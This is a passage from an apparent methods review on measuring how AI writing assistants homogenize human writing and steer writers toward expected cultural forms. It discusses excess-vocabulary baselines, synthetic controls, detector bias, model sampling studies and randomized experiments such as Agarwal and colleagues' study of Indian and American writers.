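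The students' revisions moved the essays a short way in many different directions, as measured by text embeddings. The models' revisions moved them farther and in a common direction, into a region where no student's essay lay. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the words in the first and second drafts was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 for the students. For the models' general revisions, it averaged 0.48 with Claude Haiku, the most restrained of the three models, and exceeded 0.7 for many essays with GPT-5 mini. These revisions also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, removing much of the first-person voice.

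Requests for grammar corrections alone had a far smaller effect. Without the expert's comments, the average shift in meaning was 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for what Abdulhai and colleagues call minimal edits. The prompt for minimal edits allowed more extensive changes than that name suggests, since it told the model to "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." Adding the expert's comments to the grammar request roughly tripled the shift on a second embedding measure, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Some of the comments were about claims and evidence, so part of the larger shift may come from a model following the expert's advice.

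A small average shift can still include a serious change. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons and that America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the first claim, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the claim that America was not ready. A grammar-only assistant still comes much closer to removal than a general reviser does, but an evaluator has to read a sample of the edits to find reversals like this one.

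Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a new study in which 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote essays on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini available. Of the 55, 28 generated little or no text with the model, and their essays resembled those of the control group. GPT-4o classified the essays by the side they took, and the share that took no side was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than in the control group. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than the control group did, but were about as satisfied with them.

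The comparison with heavy users is no longer randomized, because participants chose how much to use the model. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write. If the light users were neutral as often as the control group, the increase across all 55 would be about 34 percent. This self-selection could not occur in the experiment with the 2021 essays, because the models revised every draft.

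### Projecting what word use would have been

A baseline can also be a forecast from earlier writing. The excess-vocabulary method is modelled on estimates of excess deaths in the pandemic, which compare recorded deaths with the number expected from earlier years. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2024) applies the method to 14.4 million biomedical abstracts. For each word, it calculates the share of abstracts containing that word in 2021 and 2022, extends a straight line to 2024, and compares the projected share f₀ with the observed share f. The difference f − f₀ highlights excess use of common words, and the ratio f/f₀ highlights excess use of rare ones. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected, and the share containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than projected.

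Kobak and colleagues ran the same calculation for earlier years to see whether such jumps are normal. The pandemic had also produced a surge, but of words related to the disease, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". The surge of 2024 consisted almost entirely of style words, which fit any topic. The researchers counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a group of these style words, and estimated that a model had processed at least 10 percent of that year's abstracts.

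The method's latest version is Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. It covers 1.2 million full papers, fits the line to the five years from 2018 to 2022 and sharpens the estimate. Let β be the share of papers written with a model's help, and let f_AI be the share of those papers that contain the word. Then

f = (1 − β) f₀ + β f_AI

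Nobody can observe f_AI directly, but it cannot exceed 1, so β is at least (f − f₀)/(1 − f₀). In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts against a projected 33 percent, so at least 0.17/0.67, or 25 percent, were written with a model's help. With a well-chosen set of marker words, nearly every assisted paper contains at least one of them, so f_AI is close to 1 and the lower bound approximates β. For full papers in December 2025, this estimate was 89 percent.

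A single section can put a paper in the 89 percent, so the figure doesn't mean that models wrote most of the text. But it shows that unassisted papers have become scarce in this genre, and older ones are increasingly the only human comparison available. The study also found that before 2023, the marker words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025, that difference had nearly disappeared.

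The forecast becomes less reliable each year. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that some people may pick up a model's vocabulary and use it when writing without assistance, while others avoid words that now sound like AI. They believe both effects are smaller than the effect of direct editing.

Researchers can check for the first of these effects in speech, because nobody can paste a model's words into a spontaneous conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked in podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often. The latest version of the study, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, covers 824,634 English episodes up to April 2026 that passed a screening for unscripted speech.

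These researchers built a synthetic control for each word, a weighted average of other words' frequencies, with weights chosen to match the word's own frequency as closely as possible before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the average estimates how often the word would have been used without ChatGPT. The researchers used comparison words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. Close synonyms were unsuitable because ChatGPT might have affected them too. Unlike a straight line extended from earlier data, a synthetic control can follow a change that affects many words at once, such as a shift in what podcasts are about.

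In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 percent above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95 percent confidence interval, 22 to 63 percent), then fell to 15 percent below it in the last six months of the data. By that time, "delve" had become notorious as a sign of AI text, and newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more frequent. When the researchers tested 28 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had appeared then, they found no comparable rise. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar increase in talks at machine learning conferences, though speakers often prepare these in writing.

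Yakura and colleagues also tested the mechanism in an experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can pick up a word from a chatbot without noticing, but it does not show how long they keep using it.

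### Following an expected form beyond the tool's users

The same method can track a cultural stereotype if "delve" is replaced with an expected form. Suppose an assistant for Indian users tends to describe Diwali with one particular phrase, and the share of school essays containing that phrase rises by one point a year, from 6 percent in 2018 to 10 percent in 2022. If that trend continued, the share would be 13 percent in 2025. If the actual share that year is 21 percent among pupils who do not use the assistant, it is 8 points above the projection, and the assistant cannot have written the phrase into those essays directly.

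These pupils may have picked up the phrase from classmates, teachers or websites that use the assistant, or from a popular film. To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator can check whether the rise began after the assistant came into use, whether it appeared first among users, and whether it is larger in schools with more users. A synthetic control made of festival phrases that the assistant rarely produces would show whether festival phrases became more common in general.

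Expected forms will often be harder to track than "delve", which was rare before ChatGPT and which ChatGPT uses heavily. A model often associates a form with a culture because the form is already common in writing by or about that culture. Naming Diwali in an essay about festivals would therefore be a poor marker, and an unusual wording would be better. An evaluator should track a set of wordings, since writers may start to avoid any one of them once it sounds like AI.

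There is little evidence so far about people who never use AI tools. Podcast speakers may well use ChatGPT themselves, and Yakura and colleagues address indirect spread only with a simulated network. In that simulation, a word favoured by one well-connected source reached simulated speakers who had no contact with that source. The result shows that such spread is possible but does not measure how much occurs.

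### Detectors and minority-language corpora

An evaluator may want to use a detector to remove AI-written texts from today's sample. Holzwarth and colleagues note that studies have repeatedly found detectors inaccurate, and the errors can affect some groups of writers more than others. A detector like Binoculars reacts to predictable text, and people writing in a second language tend to rely on common words, which are easy to predict. Dialect features could raise or lower the score.

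A low overall error rate can conceal a high error rate for a minority group. In the benchmarks that Sourati and colleagues cite, Binoculars wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of human texts. A detector that flagged 20 percent of human texts by a minority that wrote 4 percent of the sample, and 0.2 percent of everyone else's, would still have an overall error rate just under 1 percent. Removing the flagged texts would then remove a fifth of the minority's human writing, probably the plainest fifth. Evaluators can measure the error rate for each group by running the detector on that group's texts in the pre-AI baseline, where every flag is an error.

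Word-based methods are also biased, because a group can seem to use AI less when its members hide it better. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may be better at noticing a model's style words and deleting them.

For minority languages, the main difficulty is that the corpus is often too small to show a change in spread. If a measure is roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimated from n texts is about √(2/(n − 1)) of the variance, or 20 percent for 50 texts and 4.5 percent for 1,000. With 50 old texts and 50 new ones, an evaluator could easily miss a fall of 21 percent, the lower end of the range that Sourati and colleagues report.

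The surviving texts are also often more formal than the writing that assistants now affect. Where the old corpus consists of newspapers, laws and schoolbooks, comparing it with today's emails would mostly measure the difference between genres. The Basque study *BERnaT* pointed out that filtering can narrow the corpus further. Translations carry over phrasing from the dominant language, so an assistant that imitates that language would seem to match a baseline that includes them.

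Programs generated some of the text that predates ChatGPT. The Wikipedia edition in Cebuano, a regional language of the Philippines, is one of the largest in the world, with about six million articles. Sverker Johansson's program Lsjbot generated nearly all of them from databases of places and species before ChatGPT existed. An evaluator who sampled this edition as pre-AI Cebuano would mostly be measuring the program's sentence templates. Within-group spread would be artificially low, and any later human writing would seem more varied by comparison.

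A few hundred texts of known origin are more useful than a large collection from the web. Dated letters, pupils' essays and transcripts of recorded speech are possible sources, provided the evaluator compares each with present-day texts in the same genre. Speakers of the language should read a sample before the evaluator calculates anything, because they will recognize translations and templates that the metadata doesn't record.

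### Pressures already present in the baseline

Even a well-matched corpus of human writing reflects pressure on writers to conform. Schools taught one spelling and marked down others, editors corrected dialect, and speakers of minority languages learned to model their letters and applications on those of a dominant language. A writer who departs from such a corpus may be recovering something that school had suppressed, and an evaluator who counted the departure as damage would be reinforcing that suppression.

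The studies above give this objection some support. The arXiv abstracts were becoming more alike before ChatGPT existed. The marker words once rare in papers from non-English-speaking countries include uncommon ones such as "exacerbating", and Holzwarth and colleagues take their earlier rarity as a rough sign of how well authors had mastered English. The later convergence makes papers from different countries sound more alike, but it also means authors face less of a language barrier, which the researchers count as a benefit.

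The objection affects how to judge a departure from the baseline, but not how to measure it. Recovery and steering should also have different effects. People who are recovering from a school norm should move toward the way they already write or speak where the norm is weak, as in private messages and conversation. They should also become less alike, since the norm had made them similar. People who are being steered should move toward the form the assistant expects and become more alike.

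In the earlier example, the group's emails average 8 politeness markers per 100 words, with a standard deviation of 3. Suppose its members learned this formality at school, and their private messages average 4, with a standard deviation of 4. With an assistant, their emails average 6, which is closer to their private messages. If the standard deviation has risen to 3.5, the change looks like recovery. If it has fallen to 1.8, the change is what a pull of 0.4 toward a target of 3 would produce. As with the random targets in the previous section, comparing texts by the same person makes the test stronger.

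The test needs informal writing or speech from the same people, which many old corpora lack. It also cannot show whether the group should keep the school norm, which some members may value as the written form that connects them with other speakers. A past corpus is only a reference point, and the writers should decide whether to return to it.

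## Finding out which forms a model expects from a culture

Unassisted writing and a pre-AI baseline show how a group writes without an assistant, but not which style a culture-fitted assistant pulls writers toward. Without knowing that style, an evaluator can mistake any move away from the default assistant's habits for a return to the group's own. For example, the number of essays about Diwali would rise whether writers were returning to the festival they had in mind or adopting the one the model associates with India.

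The regression on paired texts estimates a target, but only for a feature the evaluator has chosen to count. An evaluator who counts only honorifics will not notice that the assistant keeps suggesting "spices that tell a story". Sampling the model beforehand shows which features to count. It also gives an independent estimate of the target, and if the two estimates disagree, something other than the forms the model associates with the culture is probably influencing the writers.

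### Sampling the model

The evaluator gives the model the same writing task many times, in English and in the group's language, with and without naming the culture. Members of the group do the same task without an assistant, and the evaluator compares each of the four sets of model texts with what they wrote.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) carried out the model's half of this procedure on a large scale in *MAKIEVAL*. They prompted seven models to write texts of about 50 words on everyday topics such as food, books and clothing. A neutral prompt mentioned only "a person having dinner", an explicit one added the person's country, and an implicit one used a first name common there, such as Juan for Spain. The researchers collected 500 texts for each prompt in 13 languages. GPT-4o-mini then picked out the dishes, book titles and similar items, and software matched them to Wikidata. This public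 database gives each item one identifier in all languages, so a dish counts as the same item in a Hindi text and an English one.

Their results show why both languages belong in the design. With the neutral prompt, Llama 3 tended to mention Chinese items when writing in Chinese and Turkish items when writing in Turkish, so a prompt in the group's language is a cultural cue even if it names no country. The models also gave quite different answers in different languages. On average, only 11 to 21 percent of the items a model mentioned in either of two languages appeared in both, depending on the model. A list of expected forms collected in English could therefore miss most of the forms the same model produces for someone writing in Hindi.

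The evaluator should sample under the real assistant's conditions, with the same instructions, the same temperature and the kind of text a user would have typed so far. Zhao and colleagues ran their local models at a temperature of 0.7 and restricted them to the ten most likely words or word fragments at each step, a restriction that on its own narrows the output. The evaluator should also check the language of the replies. Before the researchers added an explicit instruction, the Qwen model they tested answered in Chinese up to 80 percent of the time when prompted in other languages.

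The number of texts sampled also matters. A form that appears in 5 percent of a model's texts will be missing from about 36 percent of samples of 20 texts, but from almost no samples of 500.

For the comparison with members' writing, a simple table of shares is a good start. The figures here are invented, in percent of essays:

| Festival | Members, unassisted | Model, no culture named | Model, India named |
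|---|---|---|---|
| Diwali | 60 | 10 | 94 |
| Christmas | 12 | 85 | 0 |
| Any other | 28 | 5 | 6 |

Diwali is an expected form here because naming India makes it far more common. It is also 34 percentage points more common than in the members' essays, and that excess could push writers away from their own choices. If the members had also chosen Diwali 94 percent of the time, the model's expectation would be accurate.

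### A score for the direction of change

The same comparison works for style counts or embeddings. Let u be the average of the members' unassisted texts, m the average of the model's texts with the culture named, and x an assisted text. The direction score is

d = (x − u) · (m − u) / |m − u|²

The score measures how far the assisted text lies along the line from the members' average, u, to the model's average, m. A score of 0 corresponds to u and a score of 1 to m. A negative score means the text lies beyond u, in the direction away from m.

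In the earlier example of politeness markers, members average 8 per 100 words. If the model's own emails average 10 when the prompt names the culture, the default assistant, whose users average 5.6, gets a mean score of (5.6 − 8)/(10 − 8) = −1.2. The assistant with the weaker pull gets −0.3. The culture-fitted assistant gets 0.4, which equals its pull because its target is also 10. Successfully removing homogenization should bring the mean score close to 0, and steering writers toward the expected form should raise it above 0, toward 1.

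A single text's score means little because members differ by a standard deviation of 3 markers, or 1.5 on this scale, so many people score above 1 without an assistant. With 100 writers using the culture-fitted assistant and 100 writing alone, the standard error of the difference in means is about 0.17. A true score of 0.4 would be a little more than two standard errors from 0.

Half of the unassisted texts should fix the line, and the other half should serve as the comparison. If the same texts are used for both, a chance error in their average shifts the starting point away from both the model's texts and the assisted texts, so the assisted texts seem to have moved toward the model. The error can be substantial for embeddings, which have thousands of numbers. With 24 unassisted essays whose average squared distance from their mean is 0.43, and a line with a squared length of 0.1, an assistant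 with no effect would score about 0.15.

Even a correctly estimated score does not measure spread, so a group whose members have all moved closer together can still have a mean of 0. The score is undefined when the model's average equals the members' average, as with the culture-fitted assistant that has a target of 8, although that assistant removes 40 percent of every difference between writers. If a model alternates between two standard images, its average falls between them, where there may be no texts, so the evaluator should first group the outputs and then draw a line to each group. The score also does not measure movement at right angles to the line. An evaluator should always report the remaining distance, |x − u − d(m − u)|, next to the score, and use the slope from paired texts to check the spread.

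### How narrow the expected forms can be

When Zhao and colleagues prompted models in English for texts about books and the United States, one unnamed model mentioned *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 texts. This was an extreme case, and in other settings the models produced more than a hundred different items per topic.

On average, the models named slightly more items when writing in a country's native language, with 26.5 different items per topic compared with 23.6 in other languages. Some advantage is to be expected, since people presumably write about their own lives in more detail than outsiders do, but there were many counterexamples across models, languages and topics. A developer therefore can't assume that switching an assistant to the local language will widen what it offers.

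These counts also don't show how concentrated the answers are. If 470 of 500 texts mention the same novel and the other 30 each mention a different one, the count is 31, yet a writer will almost always get the same suggestion. An evaluator of steering can learn more from the share of texts that mention the most common form. The matching to Wikidata left out 26 to 36 percent of the extracted items, depending on the topic, and when the researchers checked these, they found many books, songs and dishes that do not exist. An evaluator should keep these invented items in the list, because an assistant can suggest them just as easily as real ones. For a small culture, some unmatched items may be real dishes that nobody has added to the database.

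All seven models came out in 2023 or 2024, so the figures describe an older generation. *Metaphors We Compute By* (Chang, Qu and Li, 2026) is a smaller audit of a more recent model, Gemini 3 Flash. The model completed sentences such as "Death is like ..." for the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil, and with no culture specified. The audit covered five concepts and collected 20 metaphors for each combination, all in English. Although the prompt told the model to avoid clichés and shallow stereotypes, 17 of the 20 Indian metaphors for death used the same image, a clay pot that shatters so that the air inside rejoins the sky. Most of the Chinese ones described a fallen leaf returning to its roots.

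Both images are authentic. The pot comes from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, and the leaf from an old Chinese idiom. An Indian reader might well praise the cultural depth of one such essay and notice the problem only after reading ten more. Many evaluations of cultural quality judge texts one at a time, so they cannot detect this kind of expected form.

Chang and colleagues measured variety by the average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between the 20 metaphors. The average was 0.066 for death in India and 0.076 for death in China, compared with 0.228 for freedom when the prompt specified no culture. The prompt without a culture often produced more varied metaphors than the prompts with one, so naming a culture can narrow the output, but this depended on the concept. For success in India, the model used images as different as stepwells, hand-woven textiles and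 training in classical music. An evaluator who tested only success would have missed how little the metaphors for death varied.

The audit also tested whether the model's default is Western. For each concept, the researchers measured whether the default was closer to the American metaphors or to those of each other culture. In 6 of the 20 comparisons the default was significantly closer to the American metaphors, in 2 it was significantly closer to the other culture's, and in 12 there was no significant difference. The default leans toward the United States, but mostly on time and death, so an evaluator should check for this lean on each task.

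With only 20 draws, the true share of clay pots could be anywhere from about 62 to 97 percent. More fundamentally, neither study collected writing from members of the cultures, so the studies show what these models produce but not how that compares with the variety in what Indians write about death.

### Leaving the default without reaching the culture

A model's output may change when the prompt names a culture and still be unlike that culture. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested this with a survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Its 24 questions yield scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and power distance (the acceptance of hierarchy). The researchers told eight models to answer as an average person, or as an average person from one of six countries, 50 times each. They added up the absolute differences between a model's six scores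 and a country's real ones.

When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models came closest to the United States. Naming a country reduced the total distance from the six countries for seven models, so the instruction usually helps. But the total doesn't show which way a model moved. When the prompt named Japan, GPT-5's distance from the American scores rose from 87 to 318, while its distance from the Japanese scores fell only from 255 to 253. DeepSeek V3.1's distance from the Japanese scores fell from 252 to 98.

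The six scores show where GPT-5 ended up. The first column gives Hofstede's published scores for Japan, and distances calculated from them match the study's to within half a point. "Masculinity" is Hofstede's name for valuing competition over care.

| Dimension | Japan | GPT-5, no country | GPT-5, Japan named | DeepSeek V3.1, no country | DeepSeek V3.1, Japan named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 54 | 14 | 84 | 40 | 47 |
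| Individualism | 46 | 78 | −4 | 104 | 49 |
| Masculinity | 95 | 68 | 22 | 43 | 70 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 92 | 30 | 81 | 44 | 85 |
| Long-term orientation | 88 | 37 | 52 | 39 | 56 |
| Indulgence | 42 | 84 | −11 | 73 | 17 |

GPT-5's scores for power distance, individualism and indulgence moved toward Japan's but went far past them. Its individualism score started 32 points from Japan's and ended about 50 points beyond it. Its masculinity score moved away from Japan's. Luther and Brown also conclude that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 moved too far when given a country.

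These numbers make a good test of the direction score. If the line runs from each model's answers with no country named to Japan's real scores, the Japan prompt takes GPT-5 1.04 of the way and DeepSeek V3.1 only 0.77. Judged by the score alone, GPT-5 would be the better Japanese respondent. But GPT-5 ends up 114 points to the side of the line, which is itself only 108 points long, and DeepSeek ends up 42 points to the side. (These are straight-line distances, so they are smaller than the sums above.)

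The models failed differently for France. When told to answer as an average French person, all eight gave answers closer to the American scores than to the French ones, by an average of 72 points. An assistant that uses such a prompt to adapt to French users might move them toward an American style that is labeled French.

The distances should be read with caution because they depend on a constant that researchers choose for each dimension in Hofstede's formulas. Luther and Brown set the constants so that 50 lies midway between the highest and lowest of their 56 combinations of model and country. A single extreme result can therefore shift every score on that dimension. If they had left out Llama 3.1's answers for France, which gave an indulgence score of 113, all other indulgence scores would have risen by about 10. GPT-5's distance from Japan would then have fallen from 265 to 243 instead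 of from 255 to 253. The overshoot would remain, but the distance barely changed partly because of how the constants were set.

The study also measures survey answers rather than the writing people use assistants for. A model that gives Japan a high score for hierarchy may or may not write more deferential emails for Japanese users. Answers to ten of the 24 questions hardly varied between models and countries, so most of the differences come from one or two questions per dimension. The survey shows that a culture prompt can produce answers that don't fit the culture, but an evaluator still has to measure how far the same problem affects the writing task at hand.

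### Caricature and flattening

GPT-5's answers for Japan resemble a caricature as *CoMPosT* (Cheng et al., 2023) defines it for language models. The output must be recognizable as the persona in the prompt, which the paper calls individuation, and it must exaggerate the persona's characteristic features beyond what the topic calls for. Individuation alone isn't a fault, since a persona may reasonably affect what someone writes. Exaggeration without individuation isn't caricature, because the subject of a complete distortion is no longer recognizable.

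*Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of AI agents, repeats the test with its original settings and describes the test's two scores. The individuation score tests whether a simulated persona can be told apart from a default persona. The exaggeration score measures how strongly the simulation amplifies the features that link the persona to the topic. The test used GPT-3.5-turbo, 15 personas and 30 pairs of topics. The original findings are therefore about a model several generations old, but the definition still works.

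For a writing assistant, the evaluator can use texts written by members of the culture to run a stricter test. The evaluator first checks whether a classifier can distinguish the texts the model writes when the prompt names the culture from those it writes when the prompt doesn't. If it can, the evaluator then checks whether the distinguishing features are also more frequent in the culture-prompted texts than in the members' writing. Suppose politeness markers average 2 per 100 words in the model's default emails and 8 in the members' emails. A culture-prompted average of 6 would be closer to the members' average but still below it, and an average of 14 would be an exaggeration. A developer who tested only for individuation would count both as successes, because both differ clearly from the default.

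A model can also get a group's average right and still represent it badly. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. The models could both misportray the groups and flatten them, making them seem more uniform than they are. The researchers add that prompting with an identity can essentialize it, as though it determined what a person thinks. The models date from 2024 or earlier and were studied as stand-ins for research participants, but the distinction between misportrayal and flattening also applies to assistants. Misportrayal moves the model's texts away from the group's average, while flattening leaves too little variation around it, so an evaluator should compare both the average and the spread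 of the model's texts with those of texts by the group's members.

### References that a model leaves out

The expected forms so far have been things a model adds, but a model can also leave out something that people include. Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* using Dixit, a party game in which a player gives a short clue to a surreal picture and succeeds only if some but not all of the others identify the picture. The human clues come from online games played between 2012 and 2021, so they are effectively a pre-AI baseline. Six open-weight models with 9 to 35 billion parameters wrote clues for the cards people had played in 350 rounds of these games.

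For a picture of a woman in a long cloak in the snow, the human clue was "Let it go", after the song from the film *Frozen*. One model's clue was "A woman in a long blue cloak". Of the human clues, 43 percent required some cultural knowledge, compared with 3.9 percent of the models' clues. Two Gemini models rated the clues, but five of the researchers, who did not know which clues came from people, found a similar contrast in a set of 150 clues.

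In a second prompt, the researchers told the models to consider how other players would read the clue and to prefer figurative language. The clues became more figurative. On a scale from 1 to 3, one model's score rose from 1.03 to 2.61, above the human average of 2.42. The use of cultural references did not change significantly (p = 0.07) and stayed near zero. A measure that prompts an assistant for livelier or more imaginative writing could therefore produce more varied wording and still leave out the songs, stories and sayings that people refer to.

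The second prompt invited allusion, but neither prompt named a culture, so the study does not show which references the models would make if told which culture to draw on. The human players also chose which card to play, often with a clue already in mind, whereas the models had to describe a card they were given. This difference may explain part of the gap. Larger models might also do better.

An evaluator should collect forms both from the model's texts and from what members of the culture regularly do, because a list drawn only from the model's texts can't include what the model omits. The evaluator should then look for the members' forms in the model's texts. Counting references is not enough to measure recovery. An assistant that gave every Indian writer the clay pot would raise the number of cultural references, perhaps to the human level, by repeating a single one.

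The study also gives a reason not to reuse one model's list for another. The researchers described each clue by twelve surface features, such as word count and the share of nouns. Each model's clues formed a narrow cluster, partly because the prompt limited them to three to six words. The averages of the two most different models were twice as far apart as the average for people was from the average for all the models together. When a developer replaces the model behind an assistant, the expected forms may change even if the instructions stay the same, so the evaluator has to sample again.

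### Differences within one culture

A model may treat a country or an ethnic group as uniform, even though it contains different regions, generations and social classes. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) looked for regional differences among the Igbo, whose language has about 30 million speakers in southern Nigeria but appears little in training data. With native speakers, they wrote 296 questions on subjects such as kinship, funerals and proverbs. Eight models answered the questions with no persona and as five kinds of people, including a professor and a married woman, from each of two states. The states were Imo, the reference point for standard Igbo, and Ebonyi, which has an underrepresented dialect.

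On multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy differed by only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points between Imo and Ebonyi states. The researchers take this as a sign that the models treat the state as an empty label. But each question had the same correct answer for both states, so a model with detailed knowledge of both would also have scored equally. The result is consistent with the models representing the Igbo as uniform, but doesn't establish that they do. A proper test would need questions that people from the two states answer differently, or texts by writers from both states to compare with the model's.

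An evaluator should elicit expected forms with open-ended tasks. On 59 of the benchmark's questions, models had to both choose one of four options and explain the answer in their own words. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87 percent of the time, but a native-speaking linguist rated only 2.3 percent of its explanations fully correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, chose correctly 97.2 percent of the time, and 26 percent of its explanations were rated fully correct. A model's ability to recognize a custom is therefore a poor guide to what it will write about that custom, and an assistant's users see what it writes.

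Most of the wrong explanations were made up. With English prompts, the linguist classed 93 percent of all answers primarily as hallucinations. Such a model can still have expected forms for Igbo culture, but they may be plausible fabrications, like the Chinese names in the study of multilingual prompting that only sounded right. Steering writers toward these forms would move their writing away from both the default assistant and every Igbo community.

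Switching prompts from English to Igbo affected models differently. Gemini's average score for cultural accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 0.24 with English prompts to 0.78 with prompts entirely in Igbo. The two smallest models mostly stopped producing usable text in Igbo. Zhao and colleagues dropped Hausa and Yoruba, two other Nigerian languages, because the open models' output was so poor. Incoherent outputs have no stable average to measure a direction toward, so a direction score would be close to noise. In such cases, the evaluator should report that the expected form could not be measured.

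Another model cannot take over the judging either. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the other seven models' explanations, and its scores for language quality matched the linguist's 91 percent of the time. On cultural accuracy, their agreement was barely above chance, and Gemini's scores were consistently too high. However, the linguist was the only human rater, so it is unclear how far a second Igbo speaker would have agreed. People from Ebonyi might have accepted some answers that a speaker of the standard variety rejected. An evaluator working on a minority language should therefore recruit several judges from different parts of the community and record where they disagree about whether a form is theirs.

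## Randomized comparison of writing with and without an ordinary assistant

Sampling a model shows what it tends to suggest, but people may ignore or rewrite the suggestions. To measure the effect on what people write, an evaluator recruits members of a group, randomly gives some of them access to the assistant, and compares the texts written with and without it. Apart from access to the assistant, the two sets of writers then differ only by chance, and the evaluator can use statistics to estimate the likely size of those chance differences.

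When texts come from different years, changes in their length can distort measures of similarity. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined an earlier study by Liu, which found that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, relative to their previous trend. The average comment had shrunk from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stayed at about that length, and the study's embedding model rated longer comments as more similar. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81 percent of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals remained. Random assignment keeps such a drift from causing a difference between the arms, but an assistant can itself make texts longer, so the evaluator should still compare lengths between them.

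Writers in a corpus decide for themselves whether to use AI, and *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) notes that those who do probably use it selectively. A randomized study avoids this self-selection only if the evaluator analyzes all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, even those who ignored the assistant. Analyzing heavy users separately, as Abdulhai and colleagues did in one comparison, reintroduces it.

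This comparison has to come before any test of an anti-homogenization measure, because a measure can't remove a pressure that does not exist. In the 2024 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the assistant constantly suggested Christmas, but only 13.9 percent of the Indians who wrote with it (5 of 36) chose Christmas, compared with 12.5 percent of those who wrote alone. If a developer had replaced the Christmas suggestion and then found that 13 percent of users wrote about Christmas, about as many as without AI, this would not show that the change had removed any pressure, because the rate was about the same with the old assistant.

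### Indian and American writers with GPT-4o

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o, while the other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote alone. Everyone wrote four texts in English, each at least 50 words long: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

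Participants accepted 12 percent of the 12,015 suggestions they saw, but accepted suggestions made up 53 percent of the average text by an Indian participant and 42 percent of the average text by an American. With the assistant, Indians took 180 seconds per text instead of 278, and Americans took 161 instead of 232.

The researchers compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 when nobody used AI and 0.54 when everybody did, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Similarity also rose within each group, by 0.26 standard deviations among Indians and 0.33 among Americans.

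Similarity between the Indian and American texts would have risen somewhat even if the two groups had not converged, because texts that share many stock phrases resemble one another whoever writes them. The average Indian text and the average American text move closer together only if similarity between the groups rises by more than the mean of the rises within each group. The reported effect sizes suggest that similarity between the groups did rise by more than that mean.

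Cosine similarity is symmetric, so these figures do not show who moved toward whom. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared assisted writers from one country with unassisted writers from the other. Indians' writing was 0.22 standard deviations more similar to unassisted Americans' writing when they used the assistant than when they did not. Americans' writing was also more similar to unassisted Indians' writing when they used the assistant, but by only 0.12 standard deviations. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the assistant moved Indians toward American writing more than it moved Americans toward Indian writing.

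That conclusion depends on how strongly the assistant pulled each group. Let μ_I and μ_A be the average unassisted Indian and American texts, λ_I and λ_A the pulls, and q the target. If the earlier mixture holds for embeddings, the two rises in similarity are

λ_I (q · μ_A − μ_I · μ_A) and λ_A (q · μ_I − μ_I · μ_A)

The first effect (0.22) could be larger than the second (0.12) because the assistant's target lies closer to American writing, or because Indians used more of its text. If the pull is proportional to AI reliance, the difference in reliance (0.53 to 0.42) accounts for a ratio of about 1.3, while the ratio of the effects is about 1.8. The rest of the gap is consistent with a Western target. But the study does not test whether the two effects differ by more than chance, so it is less certain that the target is Western than that the two groups' writing converged. Sampling essays from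 GPT-4o alone would have shown directly where the target lies.

The researchers also trained a classifier to tell Indian from American authors by the embeddings of their texts. It was right for 90.6 percent of the unassisted texts and 83.5 percent of the assisted ones. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Indians wrote 36 of the 65 assisted emails, so always answering "Indian" would have been right for 55 percent of them. The classifier did only slightly better, which suggests that little in the embeddings still distinguished the two groups.

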